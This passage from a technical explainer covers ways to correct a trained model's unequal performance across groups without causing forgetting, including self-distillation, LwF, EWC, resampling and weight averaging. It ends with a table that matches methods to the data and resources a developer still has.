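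Showing the model a correct example solves the shortage of right answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a copy of the model with a demonstration in its prompt as the teacher. The student is the same model without the demonstration. It generates its own answer and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Models trained this way learned new tasks better than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning, and forgot substantially less. Wang and colleagues used much the same idea for Chinese dialects.

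*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) comes closer than the dialect study to separating the effect of a better-informed teacher from that of training on the model's own attempts. On programming problems, the model learned less and forgot more when fine-tuned on the teacher's successful answers than when trained on the teacher's assessments of the model's own attempts. The second approach now looks more promising than ordinary LwF on the corrective data for a speech recogniser or translation system, though neither study of self-distillation measured results by group.

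### Matching the repair to what remains

Plain fine-tuning at a low learning rate and averaging the fine-tuned weights with the old ones are baselines that take little compute, whatever resources the developer has. If either meets the limits for every group, the developer doesn't need an EWC or LwF penalty.

A developer who has the old data should mix it into the training data before adding a penalty. If group labels are also available, resampling and last-layer retraining are the first methods to try, and the developer can add a penalty computed on the advantaged groups' data if performance on one of those groups drops too far. LwF is the safer first penalty if the network relies on a shortcut, because it leaves the weights free to change. EWC makes more sense when someone saved the Fisher values, or when general inputs are available but running a second model during training is too slow.

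A developer who has only corrective data needs other inputs to use LwF. A language model can generate them. For an image classifier, the developer should look for unlabelled photographs of the groups at risk.

The hardest case is a commercial model the developer can query but not retrain. EWC is impossible without the weights. A second model can sometimes correct the outputs, as lattice rescoring did for grammatical gender. Otherwise, if the provider's terms allow it, the developer can train a new model on the old one's outputs after replacing the answers known to be wrong.

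| What the developer still has | Try first | If an advantaged group loses too much | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data with group labels | Resampling, or last-layer retraining on a balanced set | LwF or EWC on the advantaged groups | Harm to a group between the best and the worst |
| Old data without group labels | Old data mixed with repeated corrective examples | LwF on old inputs that the old model gets right | Harm to a group that nobody has identified |
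| Group labels on a small set only | Last-layer retraining on that set | An average of the old and new last layers | A network that never learned the necessary features |
| Corrective data and saved Fisher values | Low learning rate, early stopping, averaging | EWC | Weights that the repair needs but EWC holds in place |
| Corrective data only | Low learning rate, early stopping, averaging | LwF on generated text or similar unlabelled inputs | Groups missing from those inputs |
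| The old model's outputs only | A second model that corrects the outputs | A new model trained on the outputs, with known errors replaced | Errors copied from the old model |
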